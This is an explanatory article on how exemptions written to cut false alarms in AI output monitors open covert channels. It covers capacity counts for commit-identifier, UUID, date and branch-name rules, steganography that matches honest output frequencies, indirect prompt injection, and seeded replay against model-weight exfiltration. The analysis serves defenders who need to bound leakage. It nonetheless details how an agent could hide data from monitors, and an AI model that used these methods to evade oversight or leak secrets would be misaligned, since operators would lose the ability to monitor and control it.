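# How false-positive exemptions in output monitors create covert channels

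## Why output monitors get exemptions, and what a covert channel is

An output monitor is a program or model that inspects what an AI system sends out and then passes, flags or blocks it. Outputs may be chat replies, e-mails, code, images, or the calls that an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) makes to outside tools. Some monitors are simple lists of text patterns, and others are language models that read and judge each output. Companies use monitors to stop AI systems from sending out passwords, customer records and dangerous instructions, and to catch a system that has begun to act against its operator.

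Every monitor flags some harmless outputs. These alarms are false positives, and the share of harmless outputs that a monitor flags is its false-positive rate. Operators lower this rate by writing exemptions, rules that let a class of outputs pass without an alarm because such outputs are usually harmless. But an exempt class nearly always contains more than one possible output, and whoever chooses among them can use the choice to send a message. That makes the exemption a covert channel, a way of passing information that the system's designers did not intend to allow. Operators accept this risk, often without noticing it, because they need to keep the number of false alarms manageable.

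### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI system sends a million outputs a day, of which ten are attacks. Its monitor detects 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it catches nine attacks and also flags about 10,000 of the other 999,990 outputs. Reviewers must then check about 10,009 alarms a day to find the nine real attacks.

In general, if a share π of outputs are attacks, the monitor detects a share d of those, and its false-positive rate is f, then the share of alarms that are real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). This is Bayes' theorem. When π is tiny the term with f swamps everything else. Raising detection from 90% to 100% in the example adds one real alarm a day, while the false-positive rate decides whether anyone can find it:

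| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 47% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins a day, each touching ten records. Even if a detector caught every attack record, its false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

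The same thing happens with AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests a detector that does respectably on the usual measure, scoring a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time. With 2% of sessions under attack, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, even though 2% is two thousand times the attack rate in the example above. In the eleven published evaluations the paper audits, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, so the results give little idea of what a review team would face.

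Better monitors raise fewer false alarms, but they still raise some. Anthropic's system for blocking misuse of its models, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), would have refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial that scored conversations without acting on them. At that rate, a million outputs would still produce 500 refusals. An operator can also make any monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) puts a detector in front of a program that rewrites suspicious text. When set to limit false alarms, the detector let through 103 of 104 messages hidden in word choices. A more sensitive setting protected better but altered 35 of 104 clean responses.

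So operators look at which harmless outputs cause the alarms, and often find that a few types cause most of them. In the evaluation of *Parallax* (2026), a security system for AI agents, the strictest configuration blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Fourteen of the 18 came from one classifier that kept misreading ordinary file operations, e-mails and web requests as attacks. One rule that let the troublesome action types bypass that classifier brought the count to 0 of 50, which shows why exemptions are appealing. But fifty actions is a small sample (the true rate could still be as high as about 6%), and the bypassed actions still went to a second check, which not every exemption provides.

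### Five kinds of exemption

The rules that operators write differ in what they hold fixed, and so in what they leave open.

- A list of allowed destinations. A school telephone that can ring only the parents' numbers works this way. GitHub puts its Copilot coding agent behind a firewall with a recommended list of hosts that the agent may contact. The list settles where a message goes and leaves its content alone, as do lists of approved domains for web links.
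- An allowed pattern. Amazon's Macie service searches stored files for sensitive data, and AWS's *Defining sensitive data exceptions with allow lists* explains how a customer can have it ignore any text of a given form, such as every e-mail address at the customer's own domain. Text that nobody had seen when the customer wrote the rule passes too, provided it fits.
- An allowed list of exact items. Macie also accepts a list of particular strings to ignore: the names of a company's public representatives, say, or sample data that its engineers use for testing. A string one character off the list gets no exemption.
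- A tolerance for small deviations. A supermarket's self-checkout scale accepts a bag a few grams heavier or lighter than expected, because packaging varies. A monitor that recomputes an AI system's output and compares the two needs similar slack, since computers do not all round numbers alike.
- Content that a trusted signer vouches for. Customs officers wave through a sealed diplomatic bag. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes a monitor that slightly degrades every outgoing image and sound file to destroy hidden data, unless the file carries a valid cryptographic signature from an approved producer. The reason is again false positives: no classifier can reliably tell real audio from data rendered as tones. The exemption moves the problem to the producer, and Metere leaves the case of a compromised producer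 aside.

A monitor's accepted set is all the outputs it would let through at a given moment. An exemption enlarges that set. An exact list with three entries adds three strings, while a pattern can add more strings than anyone could write down. The operator who writes the rule usually considers how rarely honest outputs do harm, but a sender with something to hide cares about how many outputs the set contains, including those that honest use would never produce.

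### Lampson's bill and Simmons's prisoners

The idea of a covert channel comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The confinement problem is how to guarantee that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to send messages or write files is not enough. For instance, the owner has to receive a bill for the service, and the program can encode data in the bill. If the customer restricts the form of the bill, the leak shrinks to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it is much harder.

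The bill closely resembles an exempt output. Honest business requires it, so nobody can ban it, and the party under suspicion partly controls its content. Lampson classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel and kept the word "covert" for paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program slowing down the computer in a rhythm that another program can detect. Later writers use the term more widely. Metere, for example, applies it to data hidden in the content of a permitted message, which is the sense that matters for exemptions.

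Lampson proposed two remedies. In the stricter one, which he called masking, the customer determines what goes into the channel. For a bill, this works like a purchase order, where the customer computes the price from a published tariff and the vendor can only accept or refuse. Enforcing such control everywhere may take a lot of resources. A customer who can tolerate some leakage can use fewer resources by limiting how much information the channel can carry.

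Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The standard illustration is the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only by letters, which the warden's trusties carry and the warden reads. The warden allows this because he hopes to deceive one of them with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners accept these conditions because they need to plan an escape. A letter in cipher would conceal the plan but reveal that they had one, so they must hide it in letters that the warden can read in full without becoming suspicious.

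Simmons (1985), who first posed the problem, traces it in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* to systems for verifying a nuclear test-ban treaty. The party hosting the equipment had to be able to decrypt each outgoing message and confirm that it contained exactly what the parties had agreed. Simmons showed that a message could pass this check and still carry hidden information. Suppose every message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same correct text. The host checks either one and finds what it expected, but a receiver who can tell the two forms apart learns one extra bit from which of them arrived.

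The information lies in the choice between two acceptable messages. Simmons points out that nothing is hidden in the text itself, so reading it more closely would not help. AI systems can have a looser version of this channel. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, includes "content-selection channels" among the leaks it cannot fully close. In these channels, the agent conveys data by choosing among several legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings.

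### Bits, entropy and capacity

If an agent must end every message with one of eight permitted phrases, such as "build finished" or "waiting for review", and can choose freely among them, each choice can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such questions are enough to identify one phrase among eight, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. At 3 bits per message, a 256-bit cryptographic key fits into 86 messages, which an agent that sends a thousand messages a day would send in about two hours.

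The eight phrases will not be equally common in honest use. The benign distribution is the record of how often each output occurs in honest use, and its entropy measures how uncertain an observer is, on average, about which output will come next. If phrase i occurs with probability pᵢ, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Eight equally likely phrases give 3 bits. If instead one phrase appears half the time, another a quarter, another an eighth, another a sixteenth, and the remaining four one time in 64 each, the entropy drops to 2 bits. A sender who keeps the phrases at their usual frequencies to avoid being noticed can therefore pass at most 2 bits per message on average, compared with 3 for a sender who doesn't care about being noticed.

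Capacity is the most information, in bits per use or per unit of time, that a channel can carry reliably. If all eight phrases reach the receiver unaltered, the capacity is 3 bits per message. Suppose the operator adds a step that groups the phrases into four pairs and replaces each phrase with a fixed member of its pair. The receiver can then distinguish only four phrases, so the capacity falls to 2 bits per message. The capacity that remains after a defence is in place is called the residual capacity.

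Random interference is harder to analyse than a clean merger. The useful measure for it is mutual information, which is how much the output reduces the receiver's uncertainty about the sender's input. Capacity is the largest mutual information the sender can achieve by varying how often each input occurs. Metere estimates residual capacity by hiding random bits with working encoders, running the results through the defence and computing the mutual information between the original bits and the decoded ones. A decoder that does no better than a coin toss scores zero. The estimate applies only to the encoders tested, and a better encoder might get something through where they failed. Noise alone doesn't close a channel either. Lampson had already observed that a program whose effect on the computer is tiny, but not nil, can still send data reliably with a suitable code, though it takes longer.

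### Senders and receivers

An intruder who controls the server can also send messages through the covert channel, even if the AI model itself behaves correctly. One arrangement that Dimgba and Williams consider is a compromised decoder. The decoder is the part of the serving software that turns the model's probabilities into words, so a sender who controls it can steer the choice of words directly and knows which other words were likely under the model's probabilities.

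An agent may also send data because someone has tricked it. Agents read web pages, e-mails and the results of their own tool calls, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of these. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, requires no access to the model or the server. GitHub gives such "malicious instructions" as one reason for the Copilot firewall.

The other reason it gives is unexpected behaviour by Copilot itself. The extreme case is an agent that pursues its own aims and hides them from its operators. Evidence that deployed agents do this is thin. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on an OpenAI monitor that covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for things like coherent scheming.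 This is somewhat reassuring about open misbehaviour, but it is weaker evidence about covert channels, because a message inside an output that the monitor accepts sets off no alert.

A covert channel needs a receiver who can observe the output and knows how to read it. Metere assumes a confederate who watches what the agent sends. In the scheme that Simmons built on digital signatures, the receiver holds a secret number that the signer passed on beforehand. Dimgba and Williams give their receiver the decoding settings and don't count the overhead of sharing them, so their measured rates are slightly too high. Because the channel depends on an observer, it is worth a defender's time to check early who can see the output. A public code repository, which anyone can watch, is a much better channel to the outside than a report that only two trusted engineers can open. Some leakage is unavoidable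 once there is an observer, since an agent that can either send a message or stay silent can always convey one bit through that choice.

### The commit-identifier example

A software team has an AI agent that fixes bugs and posts a status report after each change, on a project page that people outside the company can read. Each report names the commit, the saved change in the version-control system Git. Git computes an identifier for every commit from the commit's contents. The identifier is 40 characters long, uses only digits and the letters a to f, and looks random to a reader.

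The team's output monitor looks for leaked passwords and access keys. Keys are random strings, so the monitor treats any long, random-looking string as a likely key. Commit identifiers also look like this, so they set off false alarms on nearly every honest report.

Real secret scanners often flag harmless text. In *False positives*, an issue on GitLab's tracker, a user complains that a scanning tool keeps reporting commit identifiers as Amazon cloud secret keys, and that the only remedy they know is to shorten the identifiers. In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a widely used scanner over a large sample of public code repositories. Two of its rules produced 72.4% of all detections, and many of those were commit identifiers or default configuration files. Security reviewers checked 2,000 of the scanner's alerts by hand and found that fewer than 3.4% were genuine leaks.

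One response is to stop checking for randomness altogether, as GitLab's *Disable gitleaks entropy checks* proposes for another scanner, at least as a first step. The operator in the example is more careful and exempts only strings of 40 such characters that follow the word "commit". This stops the alarms, but the rule checks only the form of the string, not whether a commit with that identifier exists. The monitor therefore can't distinguish an identifier that Git computed from 40 characters that a sender made up, and hardly anyone who reads a status report looks the commit up. The number of bits a sender can transmit this way depends on which strings the sender can get into a report.

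## Counting the bits an exemption lets through

An agent that writes its own status reports can follow the word "commit" with any string the rule accepts. The rule accepts 40 characters with 16 possibilities for each, which allows 16⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶⁰ strings, so choosing one can convey log₂ 2¹⁶⁰ = 160 bits. A 256-bit cryptographic key fits into two of these reports, whereas it took 86 messages when the agent had only eight phrases to choose from.

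The same calculation works for any exemption. One use carries at most log₂ N bits, where N is the number of outputs in the accepted set. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) derive this bound in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*. A message can't reveal more about a secret than the message's own entropy, and the entropy of a message with N possible values is at most log₂ N, which it reaches when all the values are equally likely. The bound holds for any code the sender uses, whether or not the sender and receiver share a key.

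An operator can compute the bound from the rule alone. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this bound to the scripts that agents run. A script without randomness always produces the same output from the same input, so its capacity is log₂ of the number of outputs it can produce. An analysis tool can list those outputs or overestimate their number, without measuring how often each one occurs. Overestimating is safe because it only makes the channel look larger than it is.

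### Counting what the monitor checks

The count has to follow the test that the monitor really applies, which is often looser than what the operator had in mind.

| Exemption | Accepted strings | Most bits per use |
|---|---|---|
| Commit identifier, lowercase letters only | 2¹⁶⁰ | 160 |
| Commit identifier, capitals allowed | 22⁴⁰ | 178 |
| Random UUID | 2¹²² | 122 |
| Eight digits laid out like a date | 10⁸ | 26.6 |
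| Real date within a given century | about 36,525 | 15.2 |
| Exact list of three strings | 3 | 1.6 |

A UUID (universally unique identifier) is a 128-bit label that software generates to name things like records and sessions. In version 4, the random kind, six bits mark the format, which leaves 122 for the sender. If an exemption rule accepts any 32 hexadecimal digits in the UUID layout without checking those six bits, the sender can use all 128.

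An exemption for dates can let through more bits than real dates carry. A century has about 36,525 days, so a real date within it carries about 15 bits. A simple date pattern checks only the layout of four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two more digits, so it accepts even the 99th day of the 99th month and lets through 26.6 bits. The commit rule also lets through more bits if its author ignores capitalization, as people often do to avoid one more false alarm. Each position then has 22 possibilities instead of 16, and the identifier carries 18 extra bits.

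When a message has several exempt fields, their bits add up. A report with a commit identifier, a UUID and a date can carry 160 + 122 + 15 = 297 bits, so the whole 256-bit key fits into one report. If the report also lists ten changed files and the agent can choose their order, the 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders can carry another 21.8 bits, more than the date does. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that text with very little freedom in its wording can still leak information through the order of its metadata, alternative names for the same tool argument, and timing, unless these are held fixed too.

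Sending nothing also counts as an output, so the bound for N exempt strings is log₂(N + 1) bits. The difference is negligible for a commit identifier but matters for short lists. If the exemption covers one exact string, the agent can send it or withhold it, which conveys one bit, whereas log₂ N would give zero. With three exact strings, the agent has four options, including silence, and can convey two bits. The agent can choose between sending and silence every time it could send something, so a thousand such occasions a day can carry up to a thousand bits through that choice alone.

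### Patterns with no fixed length

Some exemptions accept strings of any length. For example, a monitor might exempt Git branch names such as "fix-login-timeout" by accepting all strings of lowercase letters and hyphens with no two hyphens in a row. This rule has no single N, because the number of accepted strings depends on how long they may be.

Shannon dealt with this problem for telegraphs in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He counted the signals N(T) that a channel allows in time T, and defined capacity as the limit of log N(T) / T as T grows. For a text pattern, T is the number of characters instead of time.

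Let N(n) be the number of accepted strings with n characters. A string that ends in a letter consists of any accepted string of n − 1 characters and one of 26 letters. A string that ends in a hyphen must have a letter just before it, so it consists of any accepted string of n − 2 characters, one of 26 letters and the hyphen. Therefore

N(n) = 26 N(n − 1) + 26 N(n − 2).

Starting from N(0) = 1 and N(1) = 27, the equation gives 728 strings of two characters and 19,630 of three. Each further character multiplies the count by almost the same factor, λ. Substituting N(n) = λⁿ gives λ² = 26λ + 26, whose positive solution is λ = 13 + √195 ≈ 26.96. Each character therefore carries log₂ 26.96 ≈ 4.75 bits.

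For more complicated patterns it is easier to let a computer do this with a matrix. The method describes the pattern as a set of states, where each state stands for whatever the checker has to remember about the text so far. In the example it only has to remember whether the last character was a letter or a hyphen:

| Last character | Ways to add a letter | Ways to add a hyphen |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 26 | 1 |
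| Hyphen | 26 | 0 |

These four numbers form the pattern's transition matrix. The nth power of the matrix gives the number of ways to add n characters, and that number eventually grows at each step by a factor equal to the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is again 26.96. Any pattern that a finite set of states can describe, including ordinary regular expressions, has a matrix like this. If some strings can take more than one path through the states, they are counted more than once and the result is too high, which is again the safe direction.

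Shannon's telegraph has a very similar rule, that no two spaces may follow each other, but its symbols last for different lengths of time. This makes his formula look more complicated, though Cook (2024), in *Channel capacity of a telegraph*, points out that it contains an eigenvalue problem. With Shannon's durations, the capacity is 0.539 bits per unit of time.

The ban on double hyphens barely reduces capacity. Without it, each character would have 27 possibilities and carry 4.755 bits, and the ban removes only 0.002 bits per character. A 40-character branch name can still carry 190 bits, more than a commit identifier, even though it looks much less random. If the rule sets no maximum length, there is no limit on how many bits one use can carry. If it sets a maximum of 40 characters, allowing all the shorter names adds only about 0.05 bits to the 190. An operator who wants to reduce capacity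 should therefore start with the maximum length, since halving it halves the bits.

### Senders who match honest frequencies

The eight status phrases carried fewer bits for a sender who kept to their honest frequencies, and the same holds for any exemption. Suppose an agent may report a finished task in any of four exempt wordings, and that honest agents use one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A sender who ignores these frequencies gets log₂ 4 = 2 bits per report, and one who keeps to them gets only the entropy:

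−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits.

Counting the possible runs of reports shows where the number comes from. A sender with complete freedom has 4¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ ways to write 100 reports. If exactly 70 of them must use the common wording and ten must use each of the rare ones, the number of ways falls to 100! / (70! × 10! × 10! × 10!), or about 2¹²⁷, which is 1.27 bits per report. The same calculation for 1,000 reports gives 1.34 bits, and longer runs approach 1.36. The 256-bit key takes 128 reports at 2 bits each and 189 at the entropy rate, so a sender who matches the usual wording frequencies needs about 50% more reports.

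How much capacity a sender loses by matching honest frequencies depends heavily on the field. Most honest reports carry today's date. If 99% of them do, and the other 1% are spread evenly over the century, the entropy of the date is about 0.23 bits, compared with 15.2 bits from counting the possible dates. The sender loses almost nothing with random-looking strings, which are the ones operators most need to exempt. Honest commit identifiers, for example, already look like random draws from all 2¹⁶⁰ strings, so a sender can replace them with encrypted data, which looks just as random, and still send essentially all 160 bits.

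The relevant frequencies are conditional on everything the monitor can see. "Build failed" might appear in 10% of reports overall. But if the monitor also receives the build result, an honest agent has only one correct phrase in each case, so the remaining entropy is zero.

### Perfectly secure steganography

The theory of steganography shows that a sender who matches the overall frequencies can also avoid leaving subtler statistical traces. In 1998 Cachin defined a hiding scheme as perfectly secure if the outputs that carry a hidden message have exactly the same probability distribution as those that don't. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the condition as a Kullback–Leibler divergence of zero. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities, and it is zero only when they are identical. Wang and Moulin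 point out in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can then reliably detect the hidden message, however many outputs the tester collects.

In the simplest case, honest agents use two wordings equally often. A sender encrypts its message, which makes the bits look like coin tosses, and uses each bit to choose a wording. Honest use also looks like a series of coin tosses, so the two are statistically identical. When the wordings are not equally common, the sender needs a coupling, which is a way of pairing messages with outputs that leaves the probabilities of both unchanged. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved in 2023 that a scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it amounts to a coupling, and that among such schemes the coupling with the lowest entropy carries the most information. In an older method, from Hopper and colleagues, the sender generates ordinary outputs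 until one stands for the right bit, so each output is something the honest system could have written.

*Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that under Cachin's condition for perfect security, a sender can pass at most the entropy of the honest source per use, which is 1.36 bits in the example. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a scheme whose rate approaches this limit as the sender works with longer blocks of outputs. The sender only needs to know how many earlier outputs can influence the next one, not the honest frequencies.

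Planning messages in longer blocks lets a sender convey more bits per message, even when the blocks are very short. Pandey and colleagues consider a case where honest senders use one message two thirds of the time and another one third of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits per message. A sender who wants to pass on fair coin tosses without disturbing these frequencies can convey at most 0.46 bits per message if it handles each message separately. If it plans messages in pairs, it can convey 1.39 bits per pair, or 0.70 per message.

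The same paper gives an example in which a monitor cannot tell a leaking agent from an honest one. An agent reads incident reports and tells a receiver which of 16 routes each incident should take. Its message also has a spare field that can be 0 or 1. An honest agent fills this field at random, while a leaking agent fills it with a private bit from the incident report, which is 1 half the time. Both agents always name the correct route and put a 1 in the spare field half the time, so all the data the monitor can collect, including the correct route for every incident, look the same whether the field leaks one private bit per message or none.

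Real senders will rarely match a distribution exactly, but Pandey and colleagues found that a close match is enough. They had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, write routing messages for synthetic incidents. Their sender chose among the model's own responses to encode a private bit, preserving the responses' frequencies as closely as its samples allowed. Someone who knew the decoding rule could read the bit correctly in 97.7% of 8,192 messages. Each monitor's score was how often it ranked a leaking message above an honest one, with 0.5 expected from guessing. The monitor designed to catch this kind of selection scored 0.54.

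A monitor can do better only with information from outside the outputs. In the routing example, an auditor who also receives the true private bit behind a message can tell the two agents apart three times out of four from that one message, and more reliably with each additional one. But if the sender and receiver share a fresh secret bit for every message, the sender can use it to scramble the private bit, and then knowing the private bit doesn't help the auditor. A monitor could also remove the randomness that the sender hides behind. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes rerunning a model with the same random seed and accepting only tokens (the word pieces that models write in) that honest computation could plausibly have produced.

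### Counting bits in real web traffic

Web traffic offers the best test so far of whether this counting is practical for an operator with years of logs and hundreds of message types. In *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (2008), Borders and Prakash set out to measure how much data a compromised computer could smuggle out through ordinary browsing. They predicted each request from the web pages the computer had already received and counted only what they couldn't predict, without trying to find the secrets in it.

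Most of a web request is predictable. The browser version and preferred language rarely change, and the address usually comes from a link on an earlier page. If that page had n links, the choice among them can carry log₂ n bits. If a request doesn't match any known link, the method counts the edits needed to turn the nearest known address into the requested one. A computer under an attacker's control can send anything, but the count grows as its requests depart further from the prediction.

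The pair returned to the subject a year later in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009). A patent application of the same year, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (Borders, 2009), describes a trial with ten volunteers, who browsed normally for 30 days and made 507,505 requests. The average size of a request depended on how one measured it:

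| Method | Average bytes per request |
|---|---|
| Raw size | 980 |
| Removing the standard headers | 243 |
| General-purpose compression (gzip) | 132 |
| Prediction from earlier pages | 15.8 |

On average, the prediction method discounted about 98.5% of each request, which makes leaks far easier to see. When Borders inserted a 100-kilobyte leak into a day of browsing, it was barely noticeable in the raw traffic but stood out clearly in the adjusted count.

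The remaining average of 15.8 bytes still gives a patient sender a lot of room. It is 126 bits, about as much as a UUID. Over the month it totals 8 megabytes for the ten volunteers, or roughly 27 kilobytes per person per day, enough for more than 800 cryptographic keys of 256 bits. Most of this was certainly legitimate variation that the software had failed to predict, since requests with an exact match added only a few bytes each, while many of the others added hundreds. An upper bound still has to include any variation the defender can't explain.

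The bound falls as the defender's predictions improve, even if the traffic stays the same. In the 2008 version, the bound for a half-hour web mail session with 508 requests was 37,218 bytes. The later version also ran the scripts on each page to find the links they created, and the bound for that session fell to 3,964 bytes, even though it included request timing, which the earlier version had left out.

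Timing was one source of information that prediction could not remove. Borders divides each second into 16 slots, assuming that an observer can't time a request more precisely than that. A request that comes within three seconds of the previous one could then have arrived in any of 48 slots, which the method counts as 6 bits. In the most predictable session, half an hour on a blog, the total for 136 requests was only 262 bytes, including 118 from timing and 86 from the choice of links.

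The method has two limits that matter for AI systems. It can't measure encrypted traffic unless the operator can decrypt it, and it relies on web requests following from earlier pages. Borders and Prakash expected e-mail to be much harder to measure because most of it is free text, and a language model's prose is closer to e-mail than to a web request. The method is better suited to tool calls and status reports, which have fixed fields.

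### Upper bounds and measured zeros

A count gives the most that a channel could carry. Testers can also measure how much particular encoders get through, as Metere does. Of the fifteen encoders tested, which covered text, images and audio, fourteen had a measured residual capacity of zero.

Computing capacity from the decoder's accuracy alone can give a positive result for a channel that carries nothing. This common shortcut takes the capacity to be 1 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a, where a is the accuracy. A decoder that has lost the signal and always answers "0" will be right on roughly half of a random message, but rarely on exactly half. In one set of Metere's tests, the receiver was right on 51.6% of the bits, so the shortcut would give a capacity of 0.0007 bits, though the channel carried nothing. Metere avoids this error by using mutual information,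 which compares the original bits with the decoded ones directly.

The figure is then accurate for the encoder in question, but it is only a lower bound on what the channel can carry. In one of Pandey and colleagues' experiments, the sender generated up to sixteen candidate responses and sent the first that encoded the private bit. The measured information was 0.18 bits per message with one candidate and a fallback, 0.78 with four candidates, and a full bit with sixteen. A tester who tried only the one-candidate sender would have reported less than a fifth of what the same model could leak.

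Testing with one encoder can also miss a channel entirely. In Metere's image tests, each colour value is a number from 0 to 255, and the simplest encoder hides data in its lowest binary digit. Rounding the values to 128 levels cut the receiver's accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, but an encoder that used the next digit up got every bit through. Metere therefore rounds to 64 levels, which defeats both encoders, and accepts that one using the third digit would recover everything. Counting the values a pixel can still take would have revealed this weakness. With 64 levels for each of three colours, there are 2¹⁸ possible values, so the upper bound is 18 bits per pixel, while the measured figure for the two encoders is zero. Sending all 18 bits would leave no recognisable picture, but the bound shows how much the rounding leaves for other encoders to use.

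Even for a single encoder, a test that measures zero leakage can miss a small leak if the sample is too small. A decoder that is right 51% of the time receives about 0.0003 bits per message, and a tester needs around 10,000 trials or more to distinguish it from chance. At that rate, a system that sends a million messages a day would leak about 290 bits a day, more than a 256-bit key. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* therefore treats a test decoder's success as evidence about a channel, not as proof.

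Finding a working encoder proves that a channel is open, while a small count of the possible signals guarantees that no encoder can send much through it. The two methods give similar results for Metere's fifteenth encoder, which hides data in the overall brightness of a series of images. The defence rounds each image to one of eight brightness levels, so an image can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits in this way. An encoder that sends one bit per image still works, so the capacity is between 1 and 3 bits per image, and an operator can plan for 3.

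## Tolerated mismatches: the case of checking a model server's output

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. A company that sells access to the model has to keep them on the servers that answer its customers. An intruder who takes over such a server can read the weights but still needs a way to get them out, and the company can't block the server's answers without closing its business. The intruder can hide the weights in ordinary answers by steering the choice of words, and an accomplice posing as a customer can collect them.

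Rinberg and colleagues designed seeded replay for this threat. The monitor reruns a sample of the answers on a trusted machine and has to let some mismatches pass because of rounding differences. This tolerance is the best documented exemption. Rinberg's team derived a limit on how much information can leak through it and measured it on four models, and a later team tested it against simulated attacks.

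### Replaying an answer with the same seed

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, which is higher for more likely tokens. The serving software then draws one token at random, favoring tokens with higher logits. The draw uses pseudorandom numbers, which the software computes from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers.

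Many servers draw tokens with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. The software uses the seed to generate a noise value gᵢ for each token i, adds it to the token's logit ℓᵢ, and outputs the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

Here T is the temperature, a setting that makes the text more or less varied. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose shape ensures that each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. Suppose T is 1 and three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The natural logarithms of the probabilities can serve as logits:

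| Token | Probability | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −0.511 | 0.200 | −0.311 |
| B | 30% | −1.204 | 0.900 | −0.304 |
| C | 10% | −2.303 | −0.400 | −2.703 |

Token B wins, although A was twice as likely. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and should also get B.

A checker without the seed can only test whether a token was plausible, and all three were. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a check can be weak, because a server running a degraded version of a model could pass a test of its tokens' average probability by adjusting the temperature. A checker with the seed knows which token the server should have picked.

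The monitor logs prompts, answers and seeds, and the trusted machine checks a random selection that the server can't predict. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, checking 460 messages gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The trusted machine runs each selected prompt and its logged answer through the model in one pass, which yields the logits at every position given the tokens the server sent. If it generated a new answer instead, a single different token would change the rest of the text. The single pass also uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generation does. The machine then adds the noise from the logged seed to the logits and compares the highest-scoring token at each position with the logged one.

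All this holds only if the server has no other way to signal, such as the timing of its answers, and the intruder cannot reach the log or the trusted machine or control the seeds. An intruder who controlled the seeds could try many and keep whichever answer suited them, and it would pass every replay because it would be exactly right for its seed.

### Why honest servers fail an exact check

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of its additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's logits come from long chains of such sums, and the order of the additions varies with the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines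 Lab in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no random noise, produced 80 different answers.

The divergences are concentrated in a few places. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with one seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points in the text had only one continuation, and nearly all the others had two. On their own server, running Llama 3.1 8B, 99.8% of the points had one continuation.

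Rounding matters where two tokens nearly tie. In the table above, A and B differ by less than 0.01, so an error of that size in one logit would make A win. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured the effect on honest answers. Depending on the model, roughly 10% to 40% of tokens mismatched where the two leading totals were closest, against fewer than 0.1% where they were furthest apart. Mismatches were rare per token but common per response:

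| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest responses with at least one mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% |

A monitor that required an exact match would therefore flag between 41% and 87% of honest responses, too many for any review team to handle.

Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE-1B-7B are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. A small rounding difference may become a large one by sending a token to a different sub-network. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since four models are too few to separate the effect of this design from that of their other differences.

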